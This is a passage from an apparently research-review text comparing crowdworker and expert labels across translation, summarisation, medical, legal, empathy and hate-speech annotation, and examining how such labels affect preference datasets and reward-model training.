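Läubli and colleagues also compared two human translations, one of which had been heavily edited to make the English more fluent. Translators who could read the Chinese judged the less edited version more accurate for 64% of the articles and the edited one for 27%. English-language revisers, who judged fluency without seeing the Chinese, leaned slightly towards the edited version, but the difference was not significant. In a sample of 150 sentences, the edited version dropped part of the meaning in 62 and the other version in 22.

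The translators and the revisers were language experts, but only the translators could see what was missing. An English editor would therefore be a poor choice of reference labeller for the translated story in the first section.

Läubli and colleagues recommend five changes to tests of human parity:

- Choose professional translators as raters.
- Show them whole documents.
- Judge fluency as well as accuracy.
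- Avoid reference translations that someone has edited heavily for fluency.
- Use source texts that are not themselves translations.

They admit that their evidence comes from a few raters, one language pair and news articles. WMT has still adopted some of the advice. It now prioritizes professional translators over crowdworkers, according to Haq, Castilho and Graham (2025) in *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality*.

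### Careful workers and correct labels

Finding better crowdworkers would be cheaper than hiring translators, and screening does remove careless people. Haq and colleagues recruited crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate ten German–English translations of the same material, nine by machines and one by a person. To screen the workers, they hid deliberately damaged translations, which a careful worker should score lower, and exact repeats, which should get similar scores. In the text-only version of the test, 42 of 225 workers passed.

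The human translation came last even among ratings from workers who passed the attention checks. It also came last when workers listened to the translations instead of reading them. As in WMT's earlier crowd ratings, these workers saw an English reference but not the German source, so even attentive workers could not compare the translations with the source.

Of these studies, *A Needle in a Haystack* (Zhang, Mille and colleagues, 2023), which concerned summaries, made the most thorough attempt at screening. It started with 200 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States who had at least 1,000 approved tasks and a 99% approval rate.

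In the first step, each worker read three documents and answered six yes-or-no questions about a summary of each, such as whether everything in it came from the document. Workers passed if at most one of their answers differed from the researchers' and they did not fail an attention check. Only 26 passed. In the second step, those workers had to rate 40 more summaries on how well they captured the important information, which took about an hour. Twelve finished, at a total cost of $514, or about $43 per successful worker.

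The researchers then asked the twelve to compare summaries with a reference summary and rate from 1 to 5 how much of the information in one appeared in the other. Eight completed the task, and their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.53, compared with 0.08 among 276 workers who had not gone through the screening.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the screened workers with experts on 50 of these ratings, using the median score from each group. The correlation was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.61 to 0.65, so the true correlation might be strongly negative or fairly high. GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, reached 0.83 on the same test. The study shows that screening produced consistent workers, but not whether they were accurate.

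The correlation also does not show what the workers missed. To compare two summaries, they needed patience and a clear idea of what counts as the same information, but not specialist knowledge. An editor might not have sided with the paper's experts either. In the earlier 40-summary task, the experts were three researchers in language generation, and they agreed with each other less than the best pairs of workers did.

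### Labels that need linguistic theory

Screening can find people who read closely, but some labels depend on distinctions that close readers would not make on their own. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, the study of TED talks mentioned earlier, used Appraisal theory, a linguistic account of how people express opinions. Labellers first decided whether a sentence expressed an evaluation and, if so, whether it expressed the speaker's feelings (Affect), assessed someone's behaviour or character (Judgement) or assessed a thing (Appreciation).

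Twenty-four undergraduates in linguistics studied the theory for a semester and labelled 22 talks in pairs. A senior linguist labelled 440 of the same sentences, and the researchers treated those labels as correct. The students were trainees rather than lay labellers, so the study probably understates how much ordinary readers would differ from an expert.

A typical difficulty was working out what the speaker was evaluating. For "I think it's been a weird 100 years", one student chose Judgement, probably because "weird" so often describes people. The speaker was describing a century, so the label should have been Appreciation. When another speaker mentioned people who "didn't really like the music", one student chose Affect, although the guidelines asked for only the speaker's own feelings.

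Students could agree with each other because they shared a misunderstanding. On talks about entertainment, students' agreement with each other about which sentences were evaluative was among the highest in the study, but their agreement with the linguist was among the lowest. Anyone checking only whether students agreed with each other would have counted these labels among the best.

On the finer categories, the labels from three open language models were somewhat closer to the linguist's than the students' labels were. For Affect, alpha was between 0.37 and 0.47 for each model with the linguist, compared with 0.25 for the two students and the linguist together. This comparison favours the models a little, because the students' figure also includes disagreements between the two students. On whether a sentence was evaluative at all, alpha was 0.30 to 0.35 for the models with the linguist and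 0.30 for the students and the linguist together.

Subject knowledge may have affected the results. The talks covered 11 fields, including medicine, history and psychology, and the researchers suspect that some students did not follow the subject well enough to see what the speaker was evaluating. But they also mention tiredness, weak English and differences between the students who happened to get each talk, and the study can't separate these causes.

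It also relies on one linguist, who, like all the students, was not a native English speaker. The researchers accept that several labels could be defensible for the same sentence. A low score may therefore mean that a student misunderstood the theory or read the sentence in another reasonable way.

### Trained writers and general readers

The study closest to preference labelling, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), is about literary prose. Professionally trained writers and three AI models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded.

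Twenty-eight writers trained in Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes and 516 college-educated members of the public read a human passage and an AI passage without knowing which was which. They chose the one closer to the author's style and the one that was better written, making 10,920 judgements in total.

In the first round, the researchers gave the models instructions and a few examples. In the second, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one author at a time. The table gives odds ratios, where a value above 1 favours the AI passage, followed by the approximate share of choices that went to the AI.

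| | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Style, instructions only | 0.16 (29%) | 1.06 (51%) |
| Quality, instructions only | 0.13 (27%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Style, after further training | 8.16 (74%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| Quality, after further training | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) |

The odds ratios make the preferences look stronger than they were. Each divides the odds that a reader chose the AI passage by the odds that a reader chose the human one. With only two passages to choose from, the result is the square of the odds of choosing the AI passage. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the trained writers' first-round ratios as six- to eight-fold preferences for human prose, but the writers chose the human passage somewhat less than three times as often as the AI one.

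Even so, in the first round the trained writers clearly preferred the human passages on quality, while the general readers mildly preferred the AI ones. The trained writers also agreed with one another much more, with a kappa of 0.41 on quality against 0.08 for the general readers. One general reader's choice is therefore a poor predictor of another's.

The trained writers tended to reject passages that AI-detection software identified as machine-written, while general readers did not mind them. Measurable features of style, especially the density of clichés, accounted for about 16% of this tendency, so most of it remains unexplained. After the further training, the software flagged 3% of the AI passages, down from 97%, and the trained writers came to prefer them slightly. These judgments required familiarity with literary prose but no other subject knowledge.

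The trained readers had also written the human passages, although nobody judged their own. They may have learned similar tastes from similar writing programmes, which would make them more likely to agree and to favour one another's work. That is a reason to be careful about treating their first-round verdict as correct.

### Using these labels for training

Most of these researchers collected labels to rank systems or describe texts, whereas the multilingual part of *HelpSteer3-Preference* is training data, so it is uncertain how much a model would improve if translators or editors replaced the crowdworkers. A ranking averages the labels for each system, so an error that affects all systems equally doesn't change the order. But a reward model trained on crowdworkers' labels could learn their apparent preference for literal translations.

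The choices about literary quality suggest how much the labeller could matter. Suppose a reward model used the Bradley–Terry formula to learn only the average first-round preference between human and AI passages. With the trained writers' labels, it would score the human prose about 1.0 point above the AI prose, and with the general readers' labels, it would score the human prose about 0.3 points below. Reinforcement learning would then push the language model in opposite directions depending on whose labels were used.

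A developer should prefer translators' labels for translations, which users usually can't check against the original. For literary quality, as for the condolence letters, the choice of labeller depends on who will read the result. A developer building a tool for literary magazines might choose the trained writers' labels, but the general readers' labels are probably better for an app that writes bedtime stories.

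## Comparisons of lay labellers with clinicians, scientists and other domain experts

Lay readers of a medical or legal answer may not realise that they can't check it, because a false statement can look exactly like a true one. Studies comparing lay people with domain experts have found gaps ranging from very large to almost none.

### Factual errors in confident answers

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. The researchers had five language models write how-to guides, product descriptions and news summaries, with hidden instructions to sound either cautious and unsure or authoritative and persuasive. Native English speakers from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants, then marked the errors in each response and were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked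 300 responses themselves to estimate the true error rates.

| Hidden instruction | False facts, crowd | False facts, researchers | Misstates the request, crowd | Misstates the request, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Crowdworkers and researchers ranked the response types in opposite orders by how many false facts they found. Crowdworkers found the most in the cautious responses, where the researchers found the fewest, perhaps because these responses were shorter and made fewer claims. In the authoritative responses, crowdworkers reported false facts at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate.

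The gap between the two groups is clearer than the effect of tone on the true error rate. The researchers checked only about 60 responses per instruction, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is two or three responses. They also admit that their own labels were not strictly unbiased.

Hosking and colleagues specialise in language models rather than in the subjects of the responses, so the errors the crowdworkers missed were ones that a careful non-specialist could find. Lack of time may partly explain the misses. The crowdworkers earned £0.60 per pair of responses, at a median rate above £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes checking two responses for seven kinds of error.

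In an earlier round, the researchers sometimes showed the crowdworkers a response written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers rated it lower over 97% of the time, so they were not clicking at random. But they also marked these responses down for false facts, although pairing a response with the wrong prompt doesn't make it less true. Their overall impression seems to have affected their answers to the narrower questions.

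A single quality score had the same weakness. When other crowdworkers rated responses from 1 to 5, refusing to answer lowered the score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Quality scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive a response sounded. Better responses may also sound more assertive, so this correlation alone does not show that tone caused the higher scores.

Hosking and colleagues found some evidence that reinforcement learning on human preferences strengthens the effect. Llama 2, which Meta trained this way, sounded more assertive than a Cohere model with the same quality score. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because the two models differed in other ways.

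### Medical answers

An early medical study, *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022), used a panel of clinicians and a panel of laypeople to test Google's Med-PaLM. Nine clinicians and five people in India without a medical background judged answers to 140 health questions, such as "How serious is hepatitis A?". The answers came from other clinicians, Med-PaLM and Flan-PaLM, the general model from which Google built Med-PaLM. Each answer went to one clinician, who judged it without knowing its source.

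| | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect or inappropriate content (clinician panel) | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |
| Missing important information (clinician panel) | 47.2% | 15.1% | 11.1% |
| Potentially harmful (clinician panel) | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| Helpful (lay panel) | 60.6% | 80.3% | 91.1% |

Med-PaLM's medical training made its answers more complete and less harmful, and the lay panel found them more helpful. The rate of incorrect content rose by 2.6 points, or about four answers in 140, which could easily be chance. A developer who saw only the lay ratings would have known that Med-PaLM had improved, but not that clinicians objected to something in almost one answer in five.

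The lay panel judged only whether an answer was helpful and addressed the question, so the study does not show how many errors lay people would have missed. Only one clinician judged the correctness of each answer, which would be an especially weak standard in fields such as psychiatry, where specialists often disagree.

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) separated AI answers into high and low accuracy. Lay participants rated the low-accuracy answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as doctors' answers; the average ratings were slightly higher, but not significantly. The high-accuracy answers were rated significantly higher on most measures, so participants may have noticed some of the difference in accuracy.

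Lay people do not always prefer worse medical answers, however. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review of earlier studies, reports that patients often liked the extra detail in AI answers, and that clinicians who checked such answers generally found no major harmful errors. In one of the studies, though, physicians considered a few of ChatGPT's answers potentially harmful.

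In a newer comparison, *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, three evaluators, described as beginner, advanced and expert, judged 70 pairs of answers about medicines. A physician had written one answer in each pair and ChatGPT the other.

| Evaluator | Preferred the physician's answer | Found false information in physicians' answers | Found false information in ChatGPT's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
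| Beginner | 69 of 70 | 4 of 70 | 32 of 70 |
| Advanced | 68 of 70 | 5 of 70 | 23 of 70 |
| Expert | 70 of 70 | 12 of 70 | 39 of 70 |

The evaluators agreed almost perfectly on which answer was better (Krippendorff's alpha 0.943), but much less on which answers contained false information (0.486). The 0.943 depends on how the researchers recorded the choices, as does the kappa for the stronger and weaker models in the first section. If the same choices are recorded as "physician" or "chatbot", alpha is about −0.01.

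The beginner may not be a lay labeller in the strict sense, and nobody had an answer key for the false information. Even so, the beginner's preference labels were nearly the same as the expert's, which is reassuring when one answer in a pair is clearly better. But training pairs often contain two answers from the same model, and a single false statement may be the only important difference between them.

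### Legal advice

Lay people also seem to find legal advice from a language model persuasive. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) reports three experiments, with 288 participants in total, on advice about traffic, planning and property law. When participants did not know the source, they were more willing to act on the model's advice than on a lawyer's, and a second experiment confirmed this. When they knew the source, the difference was not significant.

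In the third experiment, participants tried to tell which advice came from the model. They scored 0.59 on a measure where guessing gives 0.50 and perfect recognition gives 1. That task had an independent correct answer because the researchers knew the source of each text.

Participants who preferred the model's advice were mistaken only if that advice was worse, and their willingness to follow it doesn't show whether it was. The experiments therefore don't identify a legal error that lay people missed. They do suggest which answers lay labellers would reward, because preference labellers, like the participants, usually don't know the source of an answer.

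### Looking things up

Lay labellers could make up for some missing knowledge by searching for it. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), which combines several studies of misinformation, reports that untrained crowds often reached the same verdicts on public statements as expert fact-checkers. Workers searched for evidence and consulted several sources, and those who wrote better justifications tended to be more accurate. Accuracy was judged against the fact-checkers' verdicts, so these studies, too, measure agreement with experts.

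Searching is harder when people don't know which details matter. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 1,298 people tried to identify the underlying condition in medical scenarios and decide what to do about it. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used any source they liked. The models alone identified the condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group.

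These participants were acting as patients rather than labellers, and all three models are now old. But each scenario had a set answer, so the study could measure mistakes rather than disagreement with a panel. It suggests that lay labellers with a capable model will not always judge as well as clinicians. GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, raises the same doubt about giving lay labellers web search.

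A preference pair can make fact-checking easier. If the two answers disagree about whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, a careful labeller knows exactly what to look up. But neither answer gives the labeller a reason to search for a warning that both leave out.

### Empathy ratings from experts and crowdworkers

Some qualities can't be looked up at all, such as whether a reply makes someone feel understood. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* compares expert, crowd and model ratings of 200 conversations in which one party described a problem and the other offered support. The researchers took 50 conversations from each of four datasets, each with its own framework of questions:

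- *Empathetic Dialogues* contains short chats between crowdworkers about an emotional situation. Three questions cover empathy, relevance and fluency.
- *EPITOME* contains posts from mental-health forums on Reddit, each with a reply. Three questions ask whether the reply expresses warmth, explores the poster's feelings and communicates an understanding of them.
- *Perceived Empathy* contains written replies to people who had recorded an account of a difficult situation. Nine questions cover matters such as how understood the reply would make the person feel and how much practical advice it gives.
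- *Lend an Ear* contains four-minute chats about a workplace problem with a partner that was not human. Three of its six questions concern good listening, and the other three concern unsolicited advice, self-centred replies and dismissal of the partner's emotions.

The experts were three of the paper's authors: two senior professors of communication and a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. Each answered all 21 questions, using the same wording and scales as the crowdworkers. Each conversation had between one and eleven crowdworkers.

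The researchers compared the crowd's average rating with the median of the three experts' ratings, using a weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Across the 21 questions, kappa between crowd and experts ranged from 0.10 to 0.63, with a median of 0.33. Pairs of experts had a median kappa of 0.58. The paper reports the crowd-expert figures inconsistently, as its results table gives a range of 0.12 to 0.70 with the same median of 0.33, while its discussion gives a median of 0.20.

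Averages calculated from the table of results show that the gap between crowd and experts depended heavily on the dataset.

| Dataset | Experts with each other | Crowd with experts | Gemini 2.5 Pro with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Empathetic Dialogues* | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| *EPITOME* | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| *Perceived Empathy* | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| *Lend an Ear* | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.60 |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was closer to the experts than the crowd was on 18 of the 21 questions, with a median kappa of 0.60. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed similarly. All three models have since been superseded.

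The slight difference between Gemini's 0.60 and the experts' 0.58 does not show that Gemini is better than an expert. The experts' figure compares one person with another, whereas Gemini's compares it with the median rating of three people, which is less affected by one person's odd rating. Gemini also had an advantage over the crowd, because its prompt included a description of empathic communication and three examples scored by experts.

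Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. The researchers suggest that crowdworkers gave credit for good intentions, while experts judged what the reply did. In one chat, the supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different". Experts saw this as dismissive because it treats a personal problem as something everyone has. One of four crowdworkers agreed, but the other three took it as validation, understanding or encouragement to say more.

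In 48% of the *Lend an Ear* conversations that experts found dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. However, up to eleven crowdworkers rated each conversation, which made at least one unusual reading more likely.

The same leniency could be a problem in chatbot training data. In Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* (2026), Matthew Groh, who co-wrote the study, warns that replies such as "You did everything right, this had nothing to do with you" may avoid a hard truth. Labellers who reward kind intentions would probably like that reply, though the study did not test this.

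It is also uncertain whether the experts were right. Many of the *Perceived Empathy* questions ask how a reply would make the person seeking support feel, and for six of them the researchers had that person's own rating. The crowd's median kappa with those ratings was 0.33, and the experts' was 0.11. *Perceived Empathy* suggests that politeness inflated the ratings of both the crowd and the people seeking support. That could be true, but when the question is about someone's feelings, that person's own rating is at least as reasonable a reference as a communication expert's.

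### German TikTok comments

In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026), crowdworkers did much better when asked to identify anti-immigrant hostility in German comments on political parties' TikTok accounts. Six proficient German speakers from Prolific labelled the comments after passing a qualification test. Three or all six of them labelled each comment in the evaluation set.

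An independent domain expert then labelled 120 of those comments without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73. Agreement was 96.3% on the 81 comments that the crowd had labelled unanimously and 71.8% on the other 39.

The individual crowdworkers were much less consistent. Their average kappa with one another was 0.47, lower than the expert's average of 0.65 with each of them. One would expect this if the crowdworkers shared an understanding of hostility but made largely unrelated mistakes. The expert agreed less often with Qwen3.5, an open language model, giving the same label on 75.8% of the comments.

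In an earlier pilot, ten other crowdworkers answered the single question "Is this comment anti-immigrant?" Their agreement was low, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two labellers) of only 0.175. Many had confused criticism of immigration policy with hostility towards immigrants. Hakimi and colleagues therefore asked two questions in the main study, first whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and then whether it portrayed these groups negatively. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.43 and 0.49. The new questions may not fully explain the higher agreement, because the main study also used different workers and kept only six of the eight recruited.

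Hakimi and colleagues had no independent correct answer either. They used the crowd's majority as their standard and the expert as a check on it, so the result shows that the two agreed, not that both were right. The crowd was unanimous on only 81 comments, so the expert's true rate of disagreement with the crowd on such comments could be as high as about 10%.

### Why the two crowds differed

The crowds differ most clearly in the direction of their errors. In the main round, the strictest TikTok crowdworker marked 37% of comments as hostile and the most lenient marked 16%, but a majority vote largely cancelled out these tendencies. In the expert's sample, the crowd majority marked 38 comments as hostile and the expert marked 36. The empathy crowd as a whole tended to give higher ratings than the experts, so averaging more people's ratings could not bring it closer to them.

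The TikTok form also spelled out much of what the expert knew. Comments were short, and anyone who reads German and follows the news could apply the two questions. The empathy questions required more judgment, because raters had to decide what counts as "validating" someone's emotions. *EPITOME*'s crowdworkers, who had up to an hour of training, came closest to the experts. But that dataset also had the simplest scale, with three points, so training may not be the reason.

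Crowdworkers' lack of theory can't explain the whole gap between them and experts. Raters need no theory of communication to see how much practical advice a reply gives, yet kappa on that question was 0.34 between crowd and experts, compared with 0.77 for a typical pair of experts. Some crowdworkers may have made less effort or used the seven-point scale differently. The choice of scale also affects kappa, so the 0.73 for a yes-or-no label on TikTok and the 0.33 for ratings of empathy are only roughly comparable.

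For the TikTok comments, disagreement within the crowd was a good guide to where an expert was needed. The expert disagreed with the majority on 14 comments, and 11 of these were among the 39 that had split the crowd. A developer could have sent those 39 to the expert and accepted the majority's labels for the other 81, leaving three disagreements. The same approach would miss many of the errors that Hosking and colleagues found, because labellers don't disagree when they all trust a confidently worded answer.

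## Preference data and training experiments that use expert labels

A disagreement between crowdworkers and experts matters to a developer only if it changes the trained model. To test this directly, researchers could have both groups label the same preference pairs, train one copy of a model on each set of labels, and compare the copies on questions with known answers. No published study appears to have done this, although at least one public dataset contains the necessary labels.

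### MultiPref

In *Hybrid Preferences* (2025), Miranda, Wang and colleagues introduced the MultiPref dataset, which contains 10,461 pairs of answers from six models. Two ordinary crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair on a five-point scale, and GPT-4 also labelled the pairs. In *ResponseRank* (2025), Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues report that MultiPref has 227 human labellers and 5,323 prompts, and define its experts as people with a graduate degree in the relevant field. This makes them domain experts, though someone with a pharmacology degree may not have years of experience advising patients.

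In *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), the two experts who labelled each pair chose different labels 50.1% of the time, with A, B and a tie as the options. Jha gives no matching figure for the crowdworkers, but the published counts imply that they agreed with each other on about 55% of the pairs on which the experts agreed.

Jha compared the two groups on the 2,885 pairs where both crowdworkers agreed with each other and both experts did too. The groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs and chose opposite winners on 9.2%, or about 265 pairs. Jha calls 9.2% a floor because unanimous pairs are probably easier than the rest. Those 265 pairs are only 2.5% of the whole dataset, though. One tie-breaking rule raises the share to 29.8%, but it creates many of the extra reversals itself by awarding split votes to answer A.

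Some reversals would happen even if the two groups were identical. Suppose that four people from one group each choose the better answer 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. If they work in twos, and we keep only the cases in which each two are unanimous, they choose opposite winners in

$$\frac{2 \times 0.64 \times 0.04}{0.68^2} \approx 11\%$$

of those cases. Jha does not compare the 9.2% with a baseline of this kind. It may therefore reflect ordinary inconsistency rather than anything the experts knew.

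Jha's tests of LLM judges hint more strongly that the groups differ systematically. Three open models agreed more often with the crowdworkers' majority than with the experts', by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. If the two groups' labels differed only by chance and both groups were equally consistent, a judge should match them equally often. But the experts may have been less consistent, which would lower any judge's agreement with them. Jha suggests the models could have learned crowdworkers' preferences from their training data, but did not test this.

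Expert and lay labels produced the same ranking of the six models. Jha conjectures that reversals between the two groups' labels would affect a reward model more than a ranking, because a reward model learns from individual pairs. But unrelated errors partly average out in a reward model too, so the reversals would matter most if they followed a pattern.

MultiPref contains only 265 clear reversals, so a reward model trained on its expert labels might score everyday answers much like one trained on its crowdworker labels. A direct comparison would therefore need to test both models on questions like the one about warfarin, where a difference is more likely to appear, and use an answer key from a source outside both groups.

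### Routing pairs to people or to a language model

Miranda and colleagues built MultiPref for another purpose, which was to work out which pairs need a human label and which a language model can label instead. Their method, HyPER, searches for the mix of human and machine labels that should produce the best reward model. Miranda (2024), in *Hybrid preferences*, a blog post about the project, describes the main steps:

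1. Describe each pair by features such as the length of the prompt, the similarity of the two answers and the number of requirements in the request.
2. Make trial datasets in which different selections of pairs have human labels and the rest have GPT-4's.
3. Train a reward model on each trial dataset and test it on RewardBench, a set of pairs with known better answers. The score is the share of pairs in which the reward model ranks the better answer higher.
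4. Fit a formula that predicts this score from the number of human-labelled pairs with each feature.
5. Use the formula to predict the scores of many new mixes, and choose the mix with the highest prediction.

The formula is a quadratic regression. For a single feature, it has the form $b_0+b_1x+b_2x^2$, where $x$ is the number of human-labelled pairs with that feature. If $b_2$ is negative, each extra human label for that feature adds less than the one before, and the developer may do better to spend the money on other pairs. The developer can use the formula to search the possible mixes without training a reward model on each one.

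Reward models trained on the chosen mixes scored 7–13% better on RewardBench than those trained on human or machine labels alone. On MultiPref, a mix with about 37% human labels beat the fully human-labelled version. Miranda and colleagues also tested the reward models in best-of-N reranking, in which a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. The gain there was 2–3%. This smaller figure is probably the better guide to what a developer would gain, because Miranda and colleagues used HyPER to choose mixes that would do well on RewardBench.

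Human labels helped most on prompts of moderate complexity or moderate safety concern. Miranda suggests this may be because a model can label simple pairs as well as people can, while complex pairs may be at least as hard for people as for the model. If so, domain experts might be worth their cost on the complex pairs. HyPER cannot show whether they are, because it chooses between humans and GPT-4, not between lay people and experts.

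The same procedure could route pairs between crowdworkers and experts, since MultiPref records who gave each label. Jha quotes Miranda and colleagues as leaving differences between labellers to future work.

### Learning from disagreement without using credentials

Other methods trained on MultiPref use the level of agreement among labellers rather than which of them had a degree. In theory, a reward model trained on every individual label should give the two responses in a pair closer scores when labellers disagreed about them. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that in practice the score gaps were about the same size for disputed and undisputed pairs.

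Kaufmann and colleagues built that missing information into the training. Their method, ResponseRank, sorts comparisons by how much the four labellers agreed, then trains the reward model to give larger score gaps to comparisons with more agreement. On RewardBench 2, a newer version of the test, it scored 3.0 percentage points higher than the usual Bradley–Terry training. It also reached the Bradley–Terry model's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. Using each labeller's own statement of whether a preference was slight or clear added 0.6 points, which was not significant.

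This method could fail when expertise matters most. Suppose two crowdworkers prefer an answer that permits taking ibuprofen with warfarin, and two pharmacists prefer one that warns against it. The two-to-two split would look like a weak preference, even though the first answer is dangerous and the pharmacists agree with each other.

*RE-PO* (2025) estimates the reliability of each of MultiPref's 227 labellers during training. It trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which an LLM judge compares answers, the win rate corrected for answer length rose from 36.7% to 41.1% for Meta's Llama 3 8B and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral 7B.

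The estimates work much like Dawid and Skene's, so they too could underrate a careful expert who disagrees with a mistaken majority. Weighting labellers helped on this test, but that doesn't show that it identified the people who knew the subject.

### Trusted labels as a guide to users' votes

A developer with many lay labels and a few trusted ones could use the trusted labels to decide how much weight to give each lay label. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) did this in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* with 155,577 votes from Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. Their trusted labels covered 6,796 pairs of answers on mathematics, science and coding, and came from qualified people or from programs that checked the answers.

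Ordinary training adds up the loss on every pair. Driss and colleagues gave each pair a weight, so that the quantity to minimise became

$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on pair $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. They started with every weight at one and trained a small reward model. They then calculated how the loss on the target pairs would change if each training pair counted slightly more, raised the weights of pairs that would reduce the loss and lowered the others. Repeating these steps gave weights fitted to the trusted labels.

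On a separate set of 6,796 pairs of the same kind, the weighting cut the average loss by 15%, to 0.578, which implies a loss of about 0.68 without weighting. A reward model that gave every answer the same score would have a loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.693, so by this measure training on the users' votes alone had barely helped. But the loss also penalises overconfidence, so the unweighted model may still have ranked many pairs correctly.

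The result suggests that a fairly small trusted set can make lay labels more useful in a specialist field. It does not show how much worse the users' labels were than experts' labels would have been, because the two sources covered different pairs. Some of the gain may come from giving more weight to votes on scientific questions rather than to accurate votes.

*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) comes closer to a direct swap of labels. The researchers trained two identical copies of the open model Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, one with rewards based on a clinical benchmark's original labels and the other with rewards based on labels they had recomputed. Both copies started at 28% accuracy on 50 cases labelled by physicians. Late in training, accuracy averaged 38.4% for the copy with the original labels and 51.9% for the copy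 with the recomputed labels.

Because the copies differed only in their labels, the experiment shows that correcting labels can have a large effect on a model. But the 13.5-point gap amounts to only about seven of the 50 cases, and other analyses in the paper found gaps of 8.7 points and about one point. The labels were clinical scores rather than preferences, and the study did not compare lay labellers with experts.

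*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that existing reward models often outperform non-expert raters, so only the best human labels can improve them. If that is right, a developer would do better to buy a few expert labels than many lay ones. The argument is based on earlier studies rather than a new training experiment, and it fits questions with right answers better than questions of taste.

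### A dataset by scholars of Islamic thought

Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) trained a model on experts' preferences. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* describes their dataset, NADA, which sets out in Arabic and English how a model should answer within Islamic ethical, theological and legal traditions. Seven scholars with doctorates or in doctoral training worked on it for about a year in three teams, each under a senior scholar.

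The scholars first looked for questions that models answered badly. They compared answers from three models side by side and marked each one great, acceptable or unacceptable. They kept a question only if at least one answer was unacceptable. Common faults were presenting a disputed scholarly opinion as settled and avoiding a question that the tradition does answer.

For the questions they kept, the scholars wrote an answer, edited a model's answer, adapted outside sources or sometimes accepted a model's answer unchanged. This produced 2,782 demonstrations, which are example answers for a model to imitate. The researchers also made 5,386 preference pairs, each with an accepted answer and an unacceptable one, after leaving out a few questions on which the scholars could not agree.

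To measure the effect, the researchers trained three versions of a four-billion-parameter model based on Google's Gemma 3. The first used only their usual training data, the second added the scholars' demonstrations, and the third added both the demonstrations and the preference pairs. The three team leaders then compared the versions' answers to 150 new questions without knowing which version had written each answer. Each comparison produced about 450 judgements, and the table shows the share for each outcome.

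| Comparison | First model better | Second model better | Tie | Both fail | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual data vs demonstrations added | 14.4% | 51.3% | 19.8% | 14.4% | 0.183 |
| Usual data vs demonstrations and pairs added | 12.7% | 45.8% | 22.8% | 18.8% | 0.151 |
| Demonstrations vs demonstrations and pairs | 20.9% | 28.0% | 36.4% | 14.7% | 0.036 |

The scholars' demonstrations clearly changed the model in the direction they wanted. Part of the preference may have been for length, since answers averaged 340 words with the demonstrations and 152 without them. The researchers expected longer answers because the framework calls for context and reasoning, but their test cannot separate the effect of better content from that of greater length.

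The evidence for the preference pairs is much weaker. The difference between 28.0% and 20.9% was not statistically significant (p = 0.166), and the leaders agreed on which answers were better hardly more often than chance. The two models' answers were about equally long, so length cannot explain this result. There may have been too few pairs to have much effect, since they made up only about 3% of the preference data in training.

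The pairs may also have been less useful because of how the researchers made them. In 91% of the pairs, scholars wrote the preferred answer and a model wrote the rejected one. A model trained on these pairs could learn to tell the answers apart by style, without learning which theological distinctions made one better. Pairs of model answers with similar styles would test the scholars' judgement more directly, but they made up only 9% of the set.

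All three judges had helped define the framework. That is reasonable for checking whether a model follows it, but other scholars might have judged the answers differently. The study also had no control model trained on lay labels. Training one would require non-specialists to judge the same model answers, with the rest of the training unchanged.

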